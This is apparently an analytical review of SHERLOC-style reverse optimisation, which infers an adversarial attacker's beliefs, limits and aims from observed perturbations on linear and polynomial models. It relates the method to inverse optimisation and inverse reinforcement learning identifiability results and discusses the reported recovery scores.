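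The choice of true attackers also favoured the method. They came from around the prior, so the defender's initial beliefs were roughly right in every trial. The prior for K is centred on the defender's own model, which suits an attacker with white-box access or a good substitute model. It suits a badly misinformed attacker much less well, such as the spammer who is sure that "invoice" is a suspicious word. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between the attacker's model and the defender's, so it pulls the search towards the defender's model most strongly when the attacker's beliefs differ most from it.

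A linear attacker who wants to push the outputs as far as possible makes the same change to every input, so a candidate who matches one attack also matches the rest. This doesn't hold for a neural network, where a candidate who matches the attack on one photograph may behave quite differently on the next.

### Several attacks at once

SHERLOC's basic formula uses k observed attacks, each with its own clean input xᵢ. The defender chooses K, C and O to minimise

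Σᵢ ‖α_obs⁽ⁱ⁾ − α_opt(xᵢ; K, C, O)‖

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k. One attacker has to account for all the attacks, so a candidate who matches the first perfectly but would have done something else on the second loses out. This assumes that the same attacker made them all and did not change their beliefs, abilities or aims in between. A defender with a mixed pile of attacks would have to sort them first.

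With k attacks, each outer step requires solving k inner problems, so 1,000 outer steps with 100 attacks require solving 100,000. Choi and colleagues also ran the generic version of the search six times with restarts, which lowers the risk of settling on a poor candidate but multiplies the computation again.

The formula has no λ and no prior. The defender can add a penalty for implausible attackers or restrict the form of C or O, but neither is required. Without them, nothing pulls the estimate towards the defender's expectations or helps to choose between two attackers who match the observed attack equally well.

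The distances are also no longer squared, which makes the result less sensitive to one odd attack. Suppose an applicant submits three applications and overstates their income by 2, 2.1 and 5. Minimising the sum of squared distances would put the limit at the mean, about 3, while minimising the sum of distances puts it at the median, 2.1. The median is sensible if the 5 was a typing error. If it was deliberate, both estimates are too low, because an applicant who can overstate by 5 has a limit of at least 5. For limits on single features, the largest change the defender has seen may well be a better starting point than any average.

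### Inverse optimisation and inverse reinforcement learning

The idea of inferring a problem from its solution is much older than adversarial machine learning. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, trace it to geophysics, where scientists infer quantities they can't measure, such as the radius of the Earth's metallic core, from ones they can. Burton and Toint brought it into mathematical optimisation in the 1990s with a problem about earthquakes. Seismic waves take the quickest route through the ground, and geologists try to infer how long the waves take to cross each patch of rock from when they arrive at each station.

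Ahuja and Orlin turned this into a general problem. They start with a prior estimate of the costs and look for the smallest change to it that makes the observed solution optimal. Suppose the geologists' estimates imply that a wave takes 10 seconds by a northern route and 12 by a southern one, but the wave took the southern route. The estimates must change by at least 2 seconds in total. The geologists could lower the southern time, raise the northern time or do some of each, and they can't determine which is right from the observation alone. Ahuja and Orlin proved that if the original problem is a linear programme, with linear cost and constraints, the inverse problem is one too, provided the change is measured by either the total or the largest adjustment. Computers can therefore solve it efficiently.

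Their version requires the observed solution to be exactly optimal. Chan and colleagues call this the classical form and contrast it with a data-driven form that tolerates some misfit. The data-driven objective adds the average misfit to a weighted penalty on the parameters. If the penalty is minus the log prior, the weight is λ and the misfit is the squared distance, the result is essentially the March formula for one attack. The mathematical form therefore isn't new, but treating the attacker as the decision-maker is, and so is trying to infer their beliefs and limits as well as their aims. According to Chan and colleagues, most data-driven work estimates only the objective.

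Inverse reinforcement learning is a similar problem involving sequences of decisions. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gives methods for inferring the rewards someone is pursuing from their behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour, so the methods favour those under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

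Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), use a prior and allow the person to make mistakes. They assume the probability of an action is proportional to e^(aQ), where Q is the long-run reward the person can expect after that action, and a is the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. On a log scale, the score for a candidate reward function is a times the total Q of the observed actions, plus the log prior. Dividing by a shows that 1/a plays the same role as λ, so the prior counts for less when the observer thinks the person is more competent.

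Ramachandran and Amir treat a mistake as improbable if the person loses a lot by it, whereas Choi and colleagues treat it as improbable if it is far from the best attack. Suppose a loan applicant could add 10 years to their time at the current address but believes that each year adds only 0.001 to the score. Leaving the field alone loses them 0.01, which hardly anyone would bother about. Measured by distance, it is an error of 10, so the defender will look for some other attacker to explain it. Attackers who stop once an attack works probably pass up many such small gains, so measuring mistakes by loss seems more realistic for them.

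Chan and colleagues call the same measure sub-optimality. They report that it often makes the inverse problem easier to solve, especially for linear models, although fitting by distance has better statistical guarantees. Those guarantees wouldn't apply to the linear attacker, because they require a single best solution and the linear attacker always has at least two. Under sub-optimality, an attacker with no objective fits any observed attack perfectly, since every attack is equally good for it, so the defender has to exclude that candidate or the search will choose it.

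Ramachandran and Amir also warn against relying on the single most probable answer when several quite different answers are nearly as probable. They average many samples from the whole range of plausible reward functions. Both versions of reverse optimisation return one attacker, without showing how many others would have matched the attack almost as well.

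## Why one attack fits many attackers

For a linear model, infinitely many attackers would have made any given attack. Choi and colleagues call the set of attackers whose best attack is α the equivalence class of α, and prove a theorem about how varied that set is. For their linear attacker, K is the believed model M, C consists of the limit's matrix and budget, and O is the matrix W. According to the theorem, for any attack:

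- For any K and C, some O makes the attack optimal.
- For any K and O, some C makes the attack optimal.
- For any C and O, some K makes the attack optimal.

So a defender can't use the attack to rule out any guess about two of the components, because some choice of the third will make the guess consistent with the attack. Choi and colleagues conclude that the defender can't identify any component even when they know the other two. That is a stronger claim, because only one choice of the third component might fit, and the defender could then identify it. The proofs mostly support the claim, since they leave a lot of freedom in that choice, but there are exceptions.

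### Three attackers with the same attack

In the running example, the attacker knows the model, which returns its two inputs unchanged, and can make any change of length up to 1. Their objective is W = [[5, 2], [2, 2]], and their best attack is (0.894, 0.447) or its negative. The gain can be rewritten as

5α₁² + 4α₁α₂ + 2α₂² = 6(α₁² + α₂²) − (α₁ − 2α₂)²

The first term is at most 6, and the second costs the attacker something unless α₁ is twice α₂.

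Now take an attacker who also knows the model but cares equally about both outputs, so that W is the identity. What sets them apart is their capability, C = [[2, −2], [−2, 5]] with c = 1. Their gain is just α₁² + α₂², and their limit is

2α₁² − 4α₁α₂ + 5α₂² = (α₁² + α₂²) + (α₁ − 2α₂)² ≤ 1

The gain can reach 1 only if the last term is zero, so α₁ must again be twice α₂. The best attack is (0.894, 0.447).

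A third attacker has ordinary aims and ordinary limits (W and C are both the identity) but wrongly believes that M = [[5, 2], [2, 2]]. They expect a gain of

(5α₁ + 2α₂)² + (2α₁ + 2α₂)² = 36(α₁² + α₂²) − 7(α₁ − 2α₂)²

and they too choose (0.894, 0.447). They expect a gain of 36 and actually get 1.

The defender may not care which of the three they are facing, as long as nothing changes. But suppose the defender replaces the model with one that doubles the second feature, and all three attackers learn about it:

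| What was unusual about the attacker | Attack on the old model | Attack on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | (0.894, 0.447) | (0.570, 0.822) |
| Capability | (0.894, 0.447) | (0.763, 0.551) |
| Belief | (0.894, 0.447) | (0, 1) |

A defender who had picked the wrong attacker would have predicted the wrong response, despite a perfect match with everything they had seen.

### How the proofs work

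All three proofs construct an attacker for whom a given attack α is optimal. With W = VᵀV and C = GᵀG, the attacker's best attack is cG⁻¹s₁, where s₁ is the top right singular vector of VMG⁻¹. The given attack is therefore optimal if Gα/c = s₁, and each proof chooses the attacker so that this holds.

**Finding an objective.** Here M, C and c are fixed.

1. Choose any invertible matrix V₀ whose top right singular vector is Gα/c. This is easy, because one can pick the singular vectors and values first and multiply them together.
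2. Set V = V₀GM⁻¹. Then VMG⁻¹ = V₀GM⁻¹MG⁻¹ = V₀, which has the right singular vector.
3. Set W = VᵀV.

In the example, M and G are the identity, so any W whose leading eigenvector points along (2, 1) fits the observed attack. Eigenvalues of 6 and 1 give the original W. Eigenvalues of 100 and 1 give [[80.2, 39.6], [39.6, 20.8]], which is not a rescaling of the original and describes an attacker much more focused on that direction.

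Step 2 uses the inverse of M. Choi and colleagues state in their proof, but not in the theorem, that M must be invertible, and they don't discuss what happens when it isn't. This matters because most models have fewer outputs than inputs and so have no inverse. Suppose the model returns only its first feature, so that M = [1, 0], and the attacker can make any change of length up to 1. W is then a single positive number. Whatever its value, the best attack is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so no objective makes (0.894, 0.447) optimal.

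In general, if M and C are fixed, the best attack must have the form C⁻¹Mᵀy, where y has one entry per output. With 30 features and one output, the attack can point in only one direction in the 30-dimensional space. A defender who believes they know K and C can therefore check them against the observed attack. If its direction differs by more than noise could explain, then K, C or the assumed kind of attacker is wrong. The defender can't learn anything more about this attacker's objective, because changing a single positive number only rescales the gain.

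**Finding a belief.** Here C, c and W are fixed. Let M₀ be a matrix whose top right singular vector is Gα/c, and set M = V⁻¹M₀G. Then VMG⁻¹ = M₀, as required. This needs only the inverse of V, which always exists, so it works for any number of outputs. The simplest M₀ has Gα/c as its first row and zeros everywhere else. In the example, that gives an attacker who believes that M = [[2, 1], [0, 0]], up to scale, which means they think the model responds only to the combination of features that they changed.

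Both constructions also work only if the attack uses the whole budget, c. If the defender knows that c is 2 and sees an attack of size 1, no objective or belief explains it, because any attacker who expected the perturbation to have an effect would have done better by doubling it. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by setting c to the size of the observed attack.

To find a capability, Choi and colleagues hold M and W fixed and set C = MᵀWM, with c equal to the size of the attack. The attacker's gain is then αᵀMᵀWMα = αᵀCα, which is the same quantity that the limit caps. The observed attack reaches the cap, so no permitted attack can gain more.

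But every other attack that reaches the cap does equally well. If M and W are both the identity, this C is the identity too, and the attacker is indifferent between all perturbations of length 1. The observed attack is optimal only in the sense that no other attack is better, which is a weak explanation of why someone chose it. This is also hard to reconcile with a definition that treats the best attack as unique up to sign.

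The gap isn't in the original proof's discussion, but it is easy to close. Add to C a matrix D for which Dα = 0 and βᵀDβ is positive for every β that points in another direction. The gain from any permitted β is now

βᵀMᵀWMβ = βᵀCβ − βᵀDβ ≤ c² − βᵀDβ

so only α and −α can reach c². In the example, D = [[1, −2], [−2, 4]] works, and adding it to the identity gives [[2, −2], [−2, 5]], the capability of the second attacker above. Multiplying D by any positive number gives another capability that works.

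This repair also covers models with fewer outputs than inputs, for which MᵀWM isn't positive definite. It fails only if Mα = 0, which means the attacker believes the perturbation has no effect on the outputs. No limits would make such a perturbation the best choice for an attacker who believes other changes would have an effect. For example, an attacker who believes a model's single output is x₁ − 2x₂ would never choose (0.894, 0.447), because 0.894 − 2(0.447) = 0.

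These conditions make the theorem somewhat narrower than it looks, but its main conclusion still holds. The defender is usually unsure about all three components, and the equivalence class is then very large. With two features and two outputs, for example, M has 4 free numbers, W and C have 3 each, and c adds 1, for a total of 11, while the observed attack supplies only 2 numbers.

### Ambiguities that survive unlimited data

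This particular attacker makes the same change to every input, so observing more attacks helps only by averaging out the noise.

Non-linear models are more promising, because the best attack varies with the clean input and each attack adds a new constraint. But some changes to the attacker don't affect their attacks on any input, so the defender could never detect those changes.

Rescaling is the simplest reason one attack fits many attackers, and it shouldn't worry a defender much. Doubling W or M multiplies every perturbation's gain by the same factor, so the best perturbation stays the best. Multiplying C by 4 and c by 2 leaves the set of permitted perturbations unchanged, so the new values describe the same attacker.

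A more interesting ambiguity involves what the attacker believes. Suppose the gain is a W-weighted distance between the outputs before and after the attack. Replace the believed model M by QM, where Q is any matrix with QᵀWQ = W. If the outputs used to shift by v, they now shift by Qv, and the gain is

(Qv)ᵀW(Qv) = vᵀQᵀWQv = vᵀWv

Every perturbation has the same gain as before, so the attacker behaves identically under any limits.

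When W is the identity, Q can be any rotation or reflection, such as one that swaps the two outputs. For W = [[5, 2], [2, 2]], one possible Q is [[−1, 0], [2, 1]]. In the running example M is the identity, so QM = Q. The original attacker believes that raising the first feature raises the first output. The attacker with QM believes that doing so lowers the first output and raises the second by twice as much. Despite this difference, the defender cannot tell from any attack which of the two they are facing.

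This argument doesn't require the model to be linear. A polynomial model multiplies a matrix M by a list of terms such as x₁, x₁² and x₁x₂, and replacing M by QM gives another polynomial of the same degree. The same is true of a neural network whose last layer is linear. A richer model therefore shrinks the equivalence class but never reduces it to one attacker.

If the defender is also unsure about W, then Q can be any invertible matrix, because replacing W by (Q⁻¹)ᵀWQ⁻¹ changes O in a way that cancels the change in K. This ambiguity is more harmful because two attackers who also differ in W may still attack differently once both learn the true model, whereas two who differ only in Q become identical.

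### What a logistic attack reveals

The two-class logistic model with box limits is quite different. There the attacker moves each feature to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its believed weight. The loan applicant from earlier raised stated income by 2, lowered stated debt by 0.5 and left their years at the current address alone. Suppose the lender knows that the applicant wants a higher score and could have left any feature unchanged. The lender can then infer that:

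- the upper limit on changes to income is 2, and the applicant gives income a positive weight;
- the lower limit on changes to debt is −0.5, and the applicant gives debt a negative weight;
- for the address, either the applicant thinks it is irrelevant or they couldn't move it in the direction they wanted.

The lender has found two of the applicant's six limits exactly, which is much better than anything in the linear case. But the lender has learned nothing about how far the applicant could have lowered income or raised debt, or about the sizes of the believed weights. If the applicant's beliefs, limits and aim stay the same, every later application will show the same changes, so more data won't help either.

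The first part of the linear theorem fails for this model. If K and C are fixed and no weight is zero, there are only two objectives, raising the score and lowering it, so only two attacks are possible. Almost any observed perturbation would refute the assumed K and C.

The lender does need to know which way the applicant wants to move the score. A saboteur might file an application in someone else's name, hoping the lender will refuse it, but have the weights backwards and think that income counts against an applicant and debt in their favour. With the same limits, the saboteur also raises income by 2 and lowers debt by 0.5, because reversing both the aim and all the weights never changes the attack.

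With three or more classes, the best attack can depend on the clean input, so repeated attacks may reveal something about the sizes of the weights. But the defender can't determine the weights completely from any set of observations. The softmax function depends only on differences between the classes' scores, so adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the probabilities or the attacks.

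### The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers who infer people's rewards from their behaviour have studied this problem for much longer. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* first characterises all the reward functions that make a given pattern of behaviour optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good, much as an attacker's capability can make all the largest attacks equally good. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell chose among the candidates partly by penalising the total size of the rewards, which favours functions that are non-zero in only a few situations. Their method selects one function, but the observed behaviour doesn't support it over the others.

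Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey what economists and computer scientists have since proved. Economists call the problem identification, and their decision-maker has rewards, beliefs about what each action will lead to, and a discount factor for future rewards. Behaviour alone doesn't determine all of these. It doesn't even determine the rewards when the observer knows the rest. If r(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and h attaches an arbitrary number to each situation, then

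r(s, a) + β × (expected h of the next situation) − h(s)

leads to exactly the same behaviour, where β is the discount factor. The decision-maker collects h on arriving somewhere and pays it back on leaving, so over time everything cancels except the amount for the starting point, which they can't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is".

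This ambiguity, known as potential shaping, mostly disappears for a one-off attack, because there is no next situation. The only ambiguity left is that the gain could include any added amount that depends only on the clean input. Other results carry over more directly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the observer can't detect potential shaping or changes to rewards for events that never happen. The limits that the loan applicant never reached are hidden from the lender for a similar reason. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action is a reward function that always fits. The equivalent in security would be an attacker whose only aim is to make the observed perturbation. A defender excludes this useless answer by restricting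 the form of O in advance.

The rewards are easier to infer if the decision-maker sometimes makes mistakes, provided that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Rawat and Rust show that, in the standard model of such mistakes, one can infer the difference in value between two actions from the ratio of their frequencies, even if neither is the best. In Choi and colleagues' model, the Gaussian noise doesn't depend on how much reward a mistake loses, so with enough attacks the defender learns the best attack very precisely but nothing about how the attacker would rank the alternatives. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from the assumed noise and might shrink under a different model of attackers' mistakes.

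#### Confusing beliefs, limits and aims

Someone who never takes the motorway to work may dislike it, be unable to afford the toll, or not know it is quicker. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an inferred reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the researcher left out. A defender who considers only O would make the same mistake with the three attackers above by interpreting a false belief or an unusual limit as an unusual aim.

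The usual remedy is to fix some components by assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game, then inferred the servers' beliefs about where to aim. More often, economists assume that people's beliefs are correct (rational expectations) and infer the rewards. To do this, they also need to know the reward for one action in every situation. Assuming that an attacker has white-box access is much like assuming rational expectations. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly but make wrong predictions once the environment changes. The same thing happened to the defender who picked the wrong one of the three attackers.

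Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues proved that observing a person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the person's rewards up to a constant. For a defender, the nearest equivalent is to change the model and see how the attacks change. But the proof assumes that the observer knows the dynamics the person is responding to, and a defender can't be sure that an attacker has noticed the new model.

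*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the observer knows the rewards and infers beliefs about what follows each action. Even if the observer could see the best actions for every possible reward that depends on the current situation and the action, many sets of beliefs would still fit, all related to one another by an invertible matrix, rather like M and QM. With 10 situations and two actions in each, 180 numbers describe the beliefs. If the believed probabilities are all positive, the sets that fit vary in 90 dimensions. The ambiguity nearly always disappears if the rewards can also depend on the next situation, but few defenders will ever see one attacker pursue such a wide range of known aims.

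#### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether an ambiguity is harmful. The test groups all the reward functions that would produce the same data and checks whether every function in a group gives the same answer to the question at hand. If so, the observer doesn't need to know which one is true. A defender can therefore use any function in the group to predict the next attack on an unchanged linear model, but can't choose one arbitrarily to work out what the attacker believes or how they would respond to a new model.

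Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach the most pessimistic conclusion. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. If the planner can be anything, any reward fits any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The behaviour also fits the opposite of the true reward, combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given.

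Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such pairs, at least if one measures simplicity by the length of a computer program in a reasonable language. A pair that gives the person the opposite wants is about as simple as the real one, and some absurd pairs are simpler. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help either. The observer needs assumptions about how people's wants relate to their actions, and can't get those from behaviour alone.

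Reverse optimisation avoids the worst of this by assuming that attackers maximise their gain, apart from some noise. But an attacker's beliefs can still be badly wrong, which creates the same kind of ambiguity as a perverse planner. The saboteur who has the weights backwards is the counterpart of the person with opposite wants, and the saboteur's beliefs are no more complicated than the applicant's. The lender can dismiss the saboteur only by assuming that people who try to influence a credit score roughly know what improves it. Choi and colleagues assume something similar when they centre the prior for K on the defender's own model. This is sensible for most applications, but if the saboteur did file this one, the lender would not discover the mistake however many similar applications it collected.

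## What more attacks and prior knowledge reveal

The theorem in the previous section applies to one attack on a linear model, but defenders may see many attacks, run more complicated models or know something about the attacker in advance. To find out how much this helps, Choi and colleagues simulated attackers whose K, C and O they had set, and compared them with the attackers SHERLOC inferred.

The defenders in these experiments used either linear models (logistic regression and ridge regression, which predicts a number) or polynomial ones, which were logistic regressions that also use products of features. The published scores for the polynomial models are for degree 2, meaning squares and products of two features. Most of the data was artificial, with 2 to 16 features for the linear models and up to 32 for the polynomial ones. Three real datasets covered energy (8 features), breast tumours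 (30) and handwritten digits (16). Choi and colleagues chose the search settings on artificial data and did not retune them for the real datasets. They left out attacks too weak to affect the model.

The defender in the experiments started with a lot of information. They knew the clean inputs and the attacker's general form, as reverse optimisation requires. They also seem to have inferred only one component at a time. For example, the published formula for inferring K takes the attacker's true C and O as given.

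### Scoring an inferred attacker

Choi and colleagues first measure how far the search reduced the mismatch on the attacks it was given:

1 − (mismatch of the inferred attacker) / (mismatch of the starting guess)

Cutting the mismatch from 2 to 0.1 gives a value of 0.95. The reconstruction score is on a similar scale, but it is measured on inputs the search never used. A score of 1 means the inferred attacker makes the same attacks as the true one, and 0 means no improvement on a naive baseline. Choi and colleagues count 0.95 or more as a success.

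K, C and O each have their own recovery score, which compares the inferred parameter values with the true ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the prior guess, and a negative score is worse. Choi and colleagues don't print the formula, but if it has the same form as the one above, a score of −1 means that the search doubled the error.

### Linear models

On artificial data, the reconstruction score for linear models was at least 0.95 at every number of features. The recovery scores were mostly far lower:

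| Features | C, with eigenvalues supplied | O | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The high reconstruction scores are less impressive because a linear attacker makes the same change to every input. Choi and colleagues also report only the best configuration from the search that reached 0.95, so that figure doesn't show how well a typical configuration performs.

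The scores for C come from SHERLOC+, a variant that gives the defender extra information about the attacker. The limit √(αᵀCα) ≤ c confines the perturbation to an ellipsoid. The eigenvalues of C and the value of c determine the lengths of its axes, and the eigenvectors determine their directions. SHERLOC+ supplies the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors, so the defender knows the ellipsoid's shape and size but not its orientation. A real defender would rarely know this much, so the scores for C are best-case results.

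With two features, a defender who knows the eigenvalues of C can work out C exactly from the attack. Take the attacker from the previous section with ordinary beliefs and aims but C = [[2, −2], [−2, 5]], which has eigenvalues 1 and 6. The attack (0.894, 0.447) lies along the longest axis of the ellipsoid, which has eigenvalue 1. The other axis is perpendicular to it, so the two eigenvalues determine C. A defender who doesn't know the second eigenvalue can't distinguish this C from [[14, −26], [−26, 53]], which has eigenvalues 1 and 66 and leads to the same attack.

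With more features, the defender learns the direction of one axis but not how the others are rotated around it. An ellipsoid in d dimensions needs d(d−1)/2 numbers to fix its orientation, and the direction of the attack supplies d − 1 of them. That share is 2/d, which is 1/2 with 4 features, 1/4 with 8 and 1/8 with 16. The scores for C fall a little faster. A recovery score doesn't measure the share of these numbers that is known, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the low scores come mostly from a lack of information rather than a poor search.

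Some of the score could also come from the eigenvalues alone. If the eigenvalues are all nearly equal, C is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the defender hardly needs an attack to infer it. Choi and colleagues ran a control in which the defender received the eigenvalues but no attacks, but their recovery tables don't include the control's scores.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the set of matching attackers grows with the number of features. The scores for C fit this, but the other two columns don't decline steadily. O rises from 0.15 to 0.30 between 4 and 16 features (the text gives the bottom of this range as 0.1), and K is highest with 16. The perfect score for O with two features is also odd, because the table doesn't mark it as using eigenvalues, and without them many different W matrices would usually fit the attack. Perhaps the objective in that experiment had very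 few free parameters.

#### Worse than the prior guess

On the energy and breast tumour data, SHERLOC reconstructed the attacks perfectly, with a score of 1. But the recovery scores for C were between −5.0 and −6.4 on the energy data, −11.7 on the tumour data and between −1.9 and −8.9 on the digits, so the prior guess was a better estimate of the attackers' capability than the one inferred from the attacks. The scores for O were 0.60 on the energy data but ranged from 0.00 down to −16.7 on the digits. The scores for K were close to zero on the digits and the tumour data, at 0.07 to 0.13.

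A search can match the attack perfectly and still end far from the true C, because matching the attack doesn't limit changes to C that leave the attack the same. Suppose the true C is again [[2, −2], [−2, 5]] and the defender's prior guess is the identity matrix. The distance between them, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, is 5. If the search ends at [[14, −26], [−26, 53]], it matches the attack exactly, but its distance from the true C is 60. The assumed formula then gives a recovery score of 1 − 60/5 = −11.

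#### Repeated attacks on a linear model

Further attacks on the same linear model wouldn't correct this error, since they only help average out the noise. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, prove a similar result about people who face the same decision repeatedly, such as a patient who records what they eat each day. If the objective and the constraints are linear, the best decision is almost always a single corner of the permitted region. A range of objectives makes that corner the best choice, and seeing the decision 10,000 times doesn't narrow the range any more than seeing it once.

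Repeated observations do make the estimate of the decision itself more precise. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the expected error in this estimate is at most 2σ/√k after k observations, where σ² is the average squared size of the noise. With σ = 1, the bound is 0.2 after 100 observations and 0.02 after 10,000.

### Why different inputs help

Attacks on a polynomial model reveal more because they vary with the clean input. Suppose again that the model's score is the product of two features, and that an attacker who knows this wants to raise it. At the input (0, 100), the score depends almost entirely on the first feature, and at (100, 0) on the second. With a budget of 1, the two capabilities that were indistinguishable above lead to these attacks:

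| C | Linear model, any input | Product model at (0, 100) | Product model at (100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[2, −2], [−2, 5]] | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.91, 0.37) | (0.58, 0.58) |
| [[14, −26], [−26, 53]] | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.90, 0.44) | (0.86, 0.46) |

The attacks are still similar at (0, 100), where moderate noise could hide the difference, but they are clearly different at (100, 0). Both attackers want to raise the second feature, but the second attacker's ellipsoid is so narrow that they cannot raise it much without raising the first feature nearly twice as far.

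In a similar example from *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015), a constraint makes it impossible to infer a parameter of the decision-maker's problem. Adding an input that varies between decisions makes it possible to infer the parameter, provided the input is sometimes low enough.

#### Counting unknowns

A defender can roughly estimate how many attacks they need by comparing the number of unknown values with the number of observed ones. With 12 features, C has 78 free entries. Each attack supplies 12 numbers, so the defender needs at least 7 attacks. A degree-2 model has 90 weights per output besides the constant: 12 for the features, 12 for their squares and 66 for the products of two different features. Inferring K therefore takes at least 8 attacks for a model with one output and at least 23 for a model with three. A set of 100 attacks supplies 1,200 numbers, far more than either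 C or K needs by this count.

Having enough numbers is necessary but not sufficient, because some of them may be redundant. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) analyzes this problem for a controller that plans several steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans again from its new position. The system is linear and the controller's objective is quadratic. An observer who knows how the system works sees the controller's state (n numbers) and action (m numbers), and tries to infer p unknown numbers in its objective.

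After k observations, the observer has km numbers, so p can't exceed km. But the action is always a fixed matrix times the state plus a fixed vector. The matrix and vector together contain m(n + 1) numbers, so p can't exceed m(n + 1) either. If the state and the action are single numbers, the controller's behaviour is a straight line with a slope and an intercept. Two observations at different states determine the line, and further observations can't reveal a third unknown.

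With this controller, an observer can also predict behaviour without knowing the objective. Jin and colleagues prove that all objectives that reproduce the observed actions also agree on the action at every state in the affine hull of the observed states, meaning every point on the lines, planes and higher-dimensional flat surfaces through them. When the state is a single number, two exact observations let an observer predict the action everywhere, even if infinitely many objectives remain possible.

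### Polynomial models

Choi and colleagues recovered C and O almost perfectly with degree-2 models and artificial data. The score for C was 1.00 with 2, 4 and 12 features and 0.99 with 16, and the score for O was always 1.00. The table does not mark any of these scores as using supplied eigenvalues. The results are much better than those for linear models, where the score for C with 16 features was only 0.07 even with the eigenvalues supplied.

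K was harder to recover. Its score was between 0.02 and 0.34 with 2 features, 0.46 to 0.50 with 12, and 0.64 to 0.72 with 16. To see whether the defender simply needed more data, Choi and colleagues varied the number of attacks. The scores for C and K are for artificial data with 12 features, and those for O summarise three settings:

| Component | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks | 5,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
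| C | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.948 |
| O | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| K | 0.46–0.48 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |

The results change little beyond 100 attacks, as expected from the number of unknowns. The extra attacks can't have made C less certain, since a defender could always ignore them, so the drop in C at 5,000 attacks probably reflects a less successful search or chance differences between trials.

All these figures are for the search configuration with the best recovery score among those that passed the reconstruction test. A defender can check how well a candidate reproduces attacks, but can't compute the recovery score without the true attacker's parameters. Choi and colleagues therefore report what SHERLOC can achieve with well-chosen settings, and a defender should expect somewhat worse results. They also ran fewer trials for the larger polynomial models, though they confirmed the results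 with 16 and 24 features on separate trials.

#### Why K stops improving

Choi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of inferring K to non-identifiability in general. A more specific explanation might be the ambiguity from the previous section, where replacing the believed model M with QM, for a suitable matrix Q, leaves every attack unchanged. If the defender knows K when inferring C and O, this ambiguity would also explain why they are inferred so much more accurately.

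This explanation is somewhat uncertain because the ambiguity arises when the attacker wants to push the outputs as far as possible, measured by a weighted distance, and Choi and colleagues write out that objective in full only for linear models. The ambiguity also doesn't explain why K does better with 16 features than with 12. One could test the explanation by finding the Q that brings the inferred model closest to the true one, applying it, and scoring K again. If the score rose to nearly 1, the search would have found everything about K that the attacks could reveal. If it stayed near 0.5, something else would be wrong, such as the search getting stuck. Choi and colleagues ran a longer search for K to check for this, with three restarts of 1,000 steps each, but their tables don't give its results separately.

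#### Real data

The polynomial results on real data were mixed. On the handwritten digits, the reconstruction score for C was 0.98, but its recovery score was only between 0.19 and 0.49. O scored well, at 0.87 to 0.95. K scored poorly, at 0.31 in the table and 0.38 in the text. On the breast tumour data, the score for C was −4.4, so a non-linear model doesn't guarantee any improvement on the prior guess.

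A shortage of attacks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With 30 features, C has 465 free entries, and 16 attacks would supply 480 numbers. But real inputs tend to vary in fewer ways than artificial ones. For example, a tumour's radius, perimeter and area increase together, so a defender who sees attacks on hundreds of tumours may see nearly the same attack many times. Choi and colleagues also chose the search settings on artificial data, so those settings may suit real data less well.

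### Assuming the attacker trained on similar data

SHERLOC+ can also use a prior for K. The defender assumes that the attacker trained a substitute model on separate data from the same source as the defender's data. This prior is more informative than the one in the March version, which was also centred on the defender's model but treated every weight as equally uncertain.

For a linear model fitted by least squares, Choi and colleagues derive the prior directly. The fitted weights are a linear function of the outcomes in the training data, so Gaussian noise in the outcomes produces Gaussian errors in the weights. The defender doesn't know the true weights or the amount of noise, so they centre the prior on their own weights, estimate the noise from their model's errors, and use their training inputs to calculate how much each weight would vary between datasets.

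Suppose a lender's model gives income a weight of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, and existing debt a weight of −1.2 with a standard error of 0.5 because few past borrowers had much debt. The lender expects an applicant to believe the income weight is close to 0.8, but allows that the applicant's belief about the debt weight may be quite different from −1.2. If an attack doesn't fit the lender's own model, the search will tend to adjust the debt weight first.

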